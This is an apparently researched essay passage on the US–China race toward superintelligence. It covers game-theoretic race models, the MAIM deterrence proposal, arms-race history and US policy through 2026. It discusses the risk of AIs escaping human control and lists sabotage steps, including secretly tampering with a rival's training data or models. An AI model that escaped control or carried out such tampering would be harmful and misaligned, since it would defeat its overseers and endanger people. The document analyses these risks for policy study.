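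Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would go ahead. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build its own if the US holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will then choose the 10% risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on governments being so selfless. If Washington came to put the chance of a Chinese project at only 5%, self-interest alone would lead it to wait.

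### How rivals trade safety for speed

States can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

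A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when the maximum capability μ is higher. Taking no precautions can add at most 1 to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race if μ is 10, and recklessness usually decides it if μ is 0.1.

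Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. If μ is 1, two completely hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity falls by half, they take every precaution.

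The model's most surprising result is that giving the teams more information can make disaster more likely. For two completely hostile teams with μ set at 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak sees cutting corners as its best hope, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners too. In this model, it is never more dangerous for both teams to know nothing than for them to know one or both capabilities. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know both capabilities than only its own.

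Taken literally, this is an argument against publishing test results or spying on Chinese labs. But teams in the model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot adjust it as they learn more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

When rivals can respond to each other, seeing each other's progress can make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader will pause to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is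 harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common limit might make. In its model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. These figures are not a forecast, because the 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is more informative about why labs race. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of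 winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

### Does greater danger make restraint more likely?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to states. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning. A state can pause, which carries no risk, or race with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

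Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. If one state is far ahead, it may be rational for the leader to pause while the other races, since taking risks is the trailing state's best chance of catching up.

These results support careful development more directly than a complete halt, because a state that "pauses" in this model can still win. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states consider losing control equally bad. They argue that people increasingly recognise how bad it would be, but much of their evidence comes from open letters, American opinion polls and Western safety institutes, which reveal little about Beijing's view.

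In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) disputes the idea that greater danger discourages racing. Tan compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival deploy it. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose AGI is 80% likely to be safe, costs 1 to deploy and would cause each side a loss of 100 if it failed. In Tan's winner-takes-all case, each side has a reason to deploy first once a safe AGI is worth more than 1.25, but going first has a positive expected value only if a safe AGI is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values a "suicide region". It widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. If the possible loss doubles to 200, for example, the upper value rises to 51.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25.

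Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. They model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan considers rivals who are already racing.

The earlier example can reproduce both results. Suppose loss of control gives every country a payoff of −6, including one that held back. If *q* is 0.2, the expected payoff is −0.4 for mutual racing and −1.2 for restraint against a racer. Racing is still the better response to a racer, as in Tan's model, and restraint is still the better response to restraint. But this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 31%, restraint would be better even against a racer. Tan leaves out this possibility by comparing the leader and the follower at the same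 moment of deployment, so holding back cannot give the rival more time to be careful.

### "Against racing to AGI"

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state's choices do affect how its rival behaves. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes and are not estimates.

| | Both restrain themselves | Racing alone | Both race | Restraint against a racer |
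|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers go beyond misaligned AI. People in charge of a well-controlled AGI could misuse it, rapid disruption could break down one institution after another, and competition could lead people to hand over more and more power to machines. Technical safety research alone would not prevent any of these. Societies would also need laws and institutions, and a race would leave less time to build them.

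Supporters of racing can reply that faster AI progress also helps safety research by giving researchers better models to study and work with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Their argument is weaker if a new model can do in a month what its predecessor did in a year. They also note that safety tests are of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping when a model fails.

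Doubts about a decisive advantage complicate the debate about nuclear weapons. Rapid AI self-improvement might give one country an overwhelming lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that had lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

After this step, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the other side does, and better if the other side races. The conclusion therefore depends on the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to think cooperation would be valuable, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

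They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because racing can convince the other side that it has to race too. In the earlier example, an American crash programme would make Beijing less confident of American restraint. If *q* were 0.2 and Beijing's confidence fell from 60% to 40%, its best choice would change from restraint to racing, even though the technology had not changed.

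### A rival who sees less danger

The case for restraint is much weaker if the two governments disagree about the danger. If Washington puts *q* at 30% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If Washington knows this, its best response in the example is to race too, despite its own fear of catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone.

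The governments might also disagree about how bad it would be to lose the race. The example assigns a value of 0 to showing restraint while the other side races, which makes losing the race much less bad than losing control. Someone who considered the two equally bad would change the 0 to −6. If *q* were 0.2, restraint would then be better than racing only if the other side was more than 87.5% likely to show restraint too.

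Each side may also think it would be more careful than the other. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates a "saviour premium". Suppose a government thinks its own AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units. Going first then reduces its expected loss from 30 units to 20. The worse the catastrophe, the stronger this reason to hurry.

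This is a serious objection, but governments can change their estimates when they see new evidence. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research even without an agreement, because no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A complacent government could learn from shared research how hard AI is to control. The research could also make AI safer and so bring *q* below 10%, which would make racing attractive again but less dangerous.

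### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner proposes to address the danger of losing control by building a lead long enough to allow a pause for safety work. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by their enmity, up to full safety, so a longer lead allows more caution. In the earlier example, a country that used its lead to reduce *q* from 20% to 5% would raise its payoff from racing alone from 2 to 3.5, which is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint.

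The American lead is several months, well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival has the strongest reason to attack the leader's project when it knows it is far behind, and that the leader has no time to spare if the rival still expects to win.

The leader would also have to be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has said it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A different administration might be more careful, but a country that starts a race now cannot know who will be in charge when it has to decide whether to pause.

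### Restraint that nobody can check

Even governments that agree about the danger need some reason to trust each other, and the less worried they are, the more trust they need. In the earlier example, a government that puts *q* at 50% should hold back if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will do the same. If it puts *q* at 12%, it needs to be more than 83% confident that its rival will hold back.

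Katzke and Futerman expect the dangers to be so great that imperfect verification would be enough, and they note that the enormous data centres such a project needs would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about the long run, because better algorithms will probably make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden progress gives another reason for doubt, since the longer a rival can conceal its work, the more it gains by abandoning restraint. A government only moderately worried about losing control would need the most reliable verification, but would probably also be the least willing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

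## How a government programme could provoke sabotage or war

A government that doubts its rival will show restraint can race or try to stop the rival's project. An American programme that openly aimed at superintelligence would give China more reason to try to stop it.

The underlying problem is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. Sarah Kreps applies this analysis to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and thinks AI makes the dilemma worse. Governments could count each other's missiles, but they cannot easily assess much of each other's progress in AI, which lies in data, private code and computing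 clusters. Companies also do most of the work, on schedules their governments did not choose.

### From a visible project to an attack

If the US government funded a project to build superintelligence before China did, Chinese officials would almost certainly notice it because of its scale. They can assume that a company's new data centre is there to serve customers, but they could not assume the same of a project whose stated purpose was to beat China.

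If Chinese leaders thought the American project might succeed, they would expect to end up at America's mercy. Promises like the ones Aschenbrenner suggests would not reassure them much, because nothing could hold Washington to its word once it had overwhelming power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise think Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

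Beijing could accept the risk, perhaps because it expected the project to fail. It could spy on the project to learn how close the Americans were and perhaps copy their work. It could also slow the project with cyberattacks, or bomb the data centres, which would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of this debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stresses that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. The outcome would depend on the gap in capabilities, and China would probably stay a great power if its AI remained nearly as good. Espionage could keep that gap small, and a government that can steal a model has little reason to bomb the building where it runs. One drawback of the strict security that Aschenbrenner wants is therefore that it would close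 off Beijing's least violent way of keeping up.

In TIME, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt ask Americans to imagine that China, not the US, was in the lead and close to building an AI that could improve itself. An American president would probably not just wait to see what happened.

### The proposal in "Superintelligence Strategy"

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They published it in March 2025, four months after the Commission proposed its AGI programme. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it depends on China accepting either permanent inferiority or the risk of an American AI escaping control. They expect China to intervene instead.

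Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use a decision tree to show what such a project could lead to. To gain a monopoly, the United States has to outpace China, avoid sabotage, keep control while AI systems design their own successors, and end up with superintelligence or a decisive weapon. If each step had, for illustration, a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. On one branch, everything goes well except that no such weapon appears. The balance of power barely changes, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave provocation. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider extreme escalation the project's typical outcome and human extinction its worst.

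They think the same fear could keep the peace if both governments recognised it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage can escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than its developers expected.
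3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles, drones or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that physical attacks would be necessary, because starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down. They also want governments to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, and to put large data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people.

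The three authors reject a government-run bid for superintelligence, but the other two parts of their strategy call for regulation, subsidies and procurement. For nonproliferation, the government would track advanced AI chips much as it tracks nuclear material, help protect model weights from theft, and make developers guard against uses such as bioterrorism. For competitiveness, it would support chip factories in the United States, secure the supply of drones, and bring AI into the armed forces.

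### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. In practice, much depends on four questions:

- Can each side detect a dangerous project?
- Do both sides know what would trigger an attack?
- Can the attacker reach the right targets and do lasting damage?
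- Is there enough time to act before it is too late?

Buildings are the easiest part of an AI programme to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily hide them underground. But an image of a building does not show what the AI inside can do. Developers themselves struggle to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve it considerably after its main training, as Abecassis points out. A foreign government has to judge all this from stolen documents and informants. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

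Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to allow them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect without inspections. It would have to threaten other targets first, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology, and that most labs are poorly protected. If they are right, spies could gather enough information for a state to make credible threats before it has inspections. But a government project with military security would be harder to spy on than a company.

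The proposed trigger is fully automated AI research, in which many AIs develop the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis objects that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the threshold without ever clearly crossing it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already do much of the coding in AI engineering. An outside observer would have to determine whether the few remaining humans were directing the research or only being informed of it.

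Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold. This comparison supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than they think, because everyone would notice a national power cut and the attacker would know it had done something hostile. A lab that let its AIs run one more stage of the research might sincerely believe it had done nothing new.

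The critics are most confident in disputing that either country could reach the other's targets. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that a developer whose training run is sabotaged can return to an earlier saved version, so one that took ten days to notice damage to a 100-day run might lose about ten days. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises Abecassis has seen, the two sides sabotaged each other constantly, and both kept going, but more slowly.

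Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the fragile AI chip supply chain for months or years. They also say MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences and may choose a less threatening line of research. This is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

Mazarr's objection about the number of targets also applies less to a Manhattan Project than to the present industry. Hundreds of commercial sites are hard to disable, but a single cluster holding most of the country's best chips would be an excellent target. Pooling the chips would speed up the work but also make an attack more worthwhile.

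The time a rival government would have to respond depends on how quickly automated research leads to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would happen too fast for anyone to identify and stop. If spies needed three months to confirm the process was under way, a rival could still negotiate before attacking if the process took a year, but if it took six weeks, the rival would have to attack on suspicion or accept that it had lost. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues add that a state might simply try to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, because it could then prevent an attack.

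Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centres. Other states can see these and would have years to respond. But factories and data centres also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary software companies, so such a rule would delay many of AI's benefits, as he acknowledges. By that standard, the United States and China both crossed the line long ago.

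### Whether a state would give in

Even a workable threat deters a state only if the threatened loss outweighs what the state hopes to gain. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses roughly as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment beyond the project, such as attacks on other industries or military forces, and that this would be far more likely to lead to war.

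Hendrycks and Khoja dispute this because the state would also lose what it spent on protecting the project and would confirm its hostile intentions by continuing despite warnings. Mutual restraint would let it keep its less dangerous AI. These costs are real, but they might look small to leaders who expected to dominate the world if they succeeded and to be subjugated if they stopped.

Mistakes are another danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. If each government had a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be about 40%. Some false alarms would lead only to more spying, but others might come during a crisis.

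Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but attribute it to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not the policy has a name, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make the result less chaotic. They regard MAIM as a temporary arrangement until governments can verify each other's restraint. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That is a worrying precedent for sabotage against China, which already has nuclear weapons and could retaliate on a scale that Iran could not.

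The two sides also disagree about whether pursuing superintelligence is itself aggression. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government might use whichever argument suits it, calling threats against its own project coercive and sabotage of its rival's project self-defence.

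### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

Mazarr's alternative rests on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and will take years to produce usable weapons and products. If so, no single moment will give one country control over the other, and the more pressing dangers will be terrorists with pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and accidents with AI systems, which bombing a Chinese data centre would do little to address.

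Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would back this up with better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, it would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure and prepare society for disruption. Mazarr thinks mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) rests on a misreading of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to attack first.

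In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient, and that an all-out race based on the hope of a lasting first-mover advantage endangers American security. On this view, a country that can ride out an attack or a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic.

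Hendrycks and Khoja would see some of these preparations as a threat. They advise states against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr sees a bunker as stabilising because it makes an attack pointless, but Hendrycks and Khoja worry that it could hide a rush to build superintelligence. Which view is right depends mainly on how fast AI advances. If progress is gradual, the rival has time to catch up with a protected project. If a leap is possible within months, the rival might decide that it has to attack before the bunker is finished.

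### Misjudged power and preventive war

Rendall and colleagues consider how an AI race could lead to war even if neither government adopted MAIM. States that agree about who would win a war can often settle a dispute without fighting, on terms that roughly reflect the expected outcome. AI makes agreement harder because it can't be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable. If one side had also secretly hacked the other's forces, the victim would enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was, and both sides could expect to win. In a fast-moving crisis, a flood of AI-generated information and propaganda would make their estimates worse.

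A state may also start a war because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army and railways would soon leave Germany unable to win. A state that expected its rival to get superintelligence might think the same way, but with far more at stake and perhaps only months to decide. Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent is disputed, but leaders might act on the fear alone. Karl Mueller makes this point in his chapter of the RAND volume that includes Kreps's. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns of an "imperative to strike first". Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to machines, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its "dead hand" system.

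But they also give good reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to stop the programme. Above all, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless computing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise doubt that governments would have the foresight to take aggressive action in time.

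The early history of nuclear weapons partly supports these doubts. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it getting the bomb. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered an attack in 1969, but neither government attacked. But a first bomb did not threaten to make a rival all-powerful. Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent that, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

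### Taiwan

An AI race could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. Beijing claims the island as its territory, and Washington deliberately leaves it unclear whether American forces would defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would raise the chance of a crisis there turning into war, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could work as sabotage, even if China had other reasons for it, because it would interrupt the supply of chips to American companies without an attack on the United States itself. American export controls already keep most of the best chips from Chinese buyers, so China would lose fewer of them than the United States would. Washington would have more reason to fight for Taiwan if it thought that the island's chip factories would determine who built superintelligence.

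However, an interruption to Taiwan's chip production would affect only future chips, while those already in American data centres would keep running. If Beijing thought an American project was three months from success, taking Taiwan would probably come too late to stop it. The incentive is stronger years earlier, when each side still needs several more generations of chips. Beijing would also have to weigh it against the usual reasons not to invade, including the likely damage to China's economy and the chance of losing. New chip factories in the United States, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, would gradually reduce what China could gain from a blockade. They would also weaken one American reason to defend the island, and Beijing might take that into account.

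### Could faster development be safer?

Drawing on the security dilemma, Kreps argues that if uncertainty causes the danger, the worst period is the one before AGI arrives, when states can only guess what their rivals have. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving through the period before AGI quickly and openly might be safer than lingering in it.

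She also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or sanctions might affect each side. American and Chinese systems would stay separate but could share some methods and assumptions, so that both governments worked from similar forecasts. If both systems showed that a planned manoeuvre would probably look like preparation for an attack, the planners might choose a different one.

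This requires more openness than states usually allow in a race. Kreps assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing this while its rival hides its work, and that China might prefer secrecy. Shared forecasts could also be wrong in the same way on both sides, and leaders might trust them too much. In the same volume, Brundage sees speed itself as the danger because competitors cut corners to be first.

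Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, a programme that shortened 20 years of suspicion to ten might do some good. If AGI is only a few years off, the uncertain period will already be short, and hurrying would shorten it only a little while leaving less time to agree on what to reveal. Her argument also fits poorly with the project Aschenbrenner has in mind, which would be fast but would depend on secrecy. It fits better with rapid development by companies that publish their test results.

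A more common defence of racing is that weakness invites aggression. In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted the "spiral model", in which threats make a frightened rival more hostile, with the "deterrence model", in which an ambitious rival takes concessions as a sign that it can demand more. The usual examples are Europe before 1914 for the spiral model and the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s for the deterrence model. Each model can be true of different rivals, and the right policy for one kind of rival is dangerous with the other. American restraint could encourage China if it wants dominance, but if it mainly fears encirclement, an American crash programme could start a race that would not otherwise have happened.

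But a country can avoid weakness without seeking a monopoly. Mazarr wants restraint, but he also wants the United States to keep investing in AI, because a country that fell far behind might itself do something desperate. A strong AI industry, secure networks and survivable nuclear forces would make Chinese aggression less attractive under either of Jervis's models. Deterring an attack does not require the ability to overpower the attacker, so those who defend a bid for decisive advantage as a way to deter China would have to show that rough equality fails to do so.

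### What past arms races suggest

Political scientists have studied whether arms races tend to end in war. Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) became wars. Only three of the other 71 (4%) became wars, a difference that would be striking if it held up.

Much of Wallace's evidence that arms races lead to war did not hold up when Paul Diehl re-examined it in 1983. Wallace had counted each world war once for every pair of countries that fought. Diehl combined these cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that ten of the 13 wars in his data began without one.

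Later studies found a weaker link. Susan Sample (1997) concluded that mutual build-ups make a dispute more likely to escalate, although her later work found little sign of this among major powers after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made them more careful. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) studied rivals before a dispute had begun, so they could test whether building up arms deters disputes. They found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals.

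The link between arms races and war counts against the idea that arming reliably keeps the peace, but it does not prove that arms races cause wars, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm. Applying it to AI takes some guesswork, since these studies measure military spending and troop numbers, while most AI spending is commercial. American technology companies could double their spending on data centres without Beijing treating it as preparation for war. A government programme openly aimed at overpowering China would look much more like the arms races in these studies. The finding for nuclear powers after 1945 would then be reassuring only as long as both sides still trusted their nuclear deterrents.

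## What Washington has funded and built in the name of the race

By December 2026, the US government had taken many steps in the name of the race with China, from offering companies land at nuclear weapons sites to becoming a large shareholder in a chipmaker. It had not started a larger programme openly aimed at overpowering China. Much of the support costs the Treasury little, because it consists of permits, leases and publicity for projects that private investors pay for.

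### Biden's memorandum and the federal sites

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, a few weeks before the Commission proposed its AGI programme. He directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, ordered a search for weak points in the AI supply chain, and offered developers voluntary testing at the government institute now called CAISI. He warned that the United States risked losing ground to "strategic competitors" if it acted too slowly. The memorandum funded no new programme, because only Congress can appropriate money.

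In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land for AI data centres. Developers would lease the land, pay to build and run the data centres, and arrange enough clean power for them. Trump revoked the order that July but kept the idea of using federal land.

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025 and later chose four for a first round, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The department's nuclear weapons agency picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government made plutonium for bombs during the Cold War. Amentum would build a data centre there with its own power plant. As of August 2026, the two sides still had to agree on the lease and get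 through permitting, safety and security reviews.

### The Action Plan after one year

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. The plan declared that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and made 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. Its underlying argument is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits for decades. This is closer to Altman's case than to Aschenbrenner's, since it depends on many people using American technology rather than on reaching AGI first. The plan did not recommend a government AGI project.

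The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence on August 27, 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. The center called this significant progress, but "completed" means that an agency had published the guidance, solicitation or other administrative product that the plan asked for. The count also weights every recommendation equally, although an agency can publish a request for comments in weeks and may need years to get a power line built.

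Agencies did best where they could act alone. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, negotiated deals that make it easier for other agencies to get commercial AI. A shared research programme has given more than 600 research teams access to computing and other AI resources. The Commerce Department set up a scheme to promote exports of complete American AI packages and received 78 applications, but by late August it had not publicly named any winners.

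Construction is much further behind. Two data centre projects, in Richmond and Ohio, have entered FAST-41, a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for grid upgrades, and federal regulators have ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres, delivered megawatts or measurably shorter waits that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America rather than the administration.

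One year is a short time to build a power plant, so the plan may still speed up construction later. But the American lead in compute came from data centres that companies had built or started without the plan.

### Stargate

Private companies run Stargate, the largest project associated with the government's race policy. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres. Trump called China a competitor and said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States. He offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity, but no federal money.

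After 18 months, the Stargate venture faced serious risks, and its organisers still had to show that they could turn the plan into working infrastructure, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian trade report based on Datacenter Knowledge's coverage. Some of Stargate is under construction. At the New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI projects that the site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nearly twice ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's current total compute.

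OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, Deutscher reported in August (*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Berg and Ho calculated that a national AGI project would need 7.4 gigawatts for its training run. If OpenAI gets power for the whole campus, it will have more than that in one place without the government ordering it. After the midterm elections in November, OpenAI's finance chief said the expansion would continue, in response to fears that the new Congress might slow the industry (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026).

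### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving scientists AI tools, supercomputers and better data. That goal differs from the Manhattan Project's, but of all these measures, the mission sounds the most like that project. Trump called it "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime programme when he created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the Energy Department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories.

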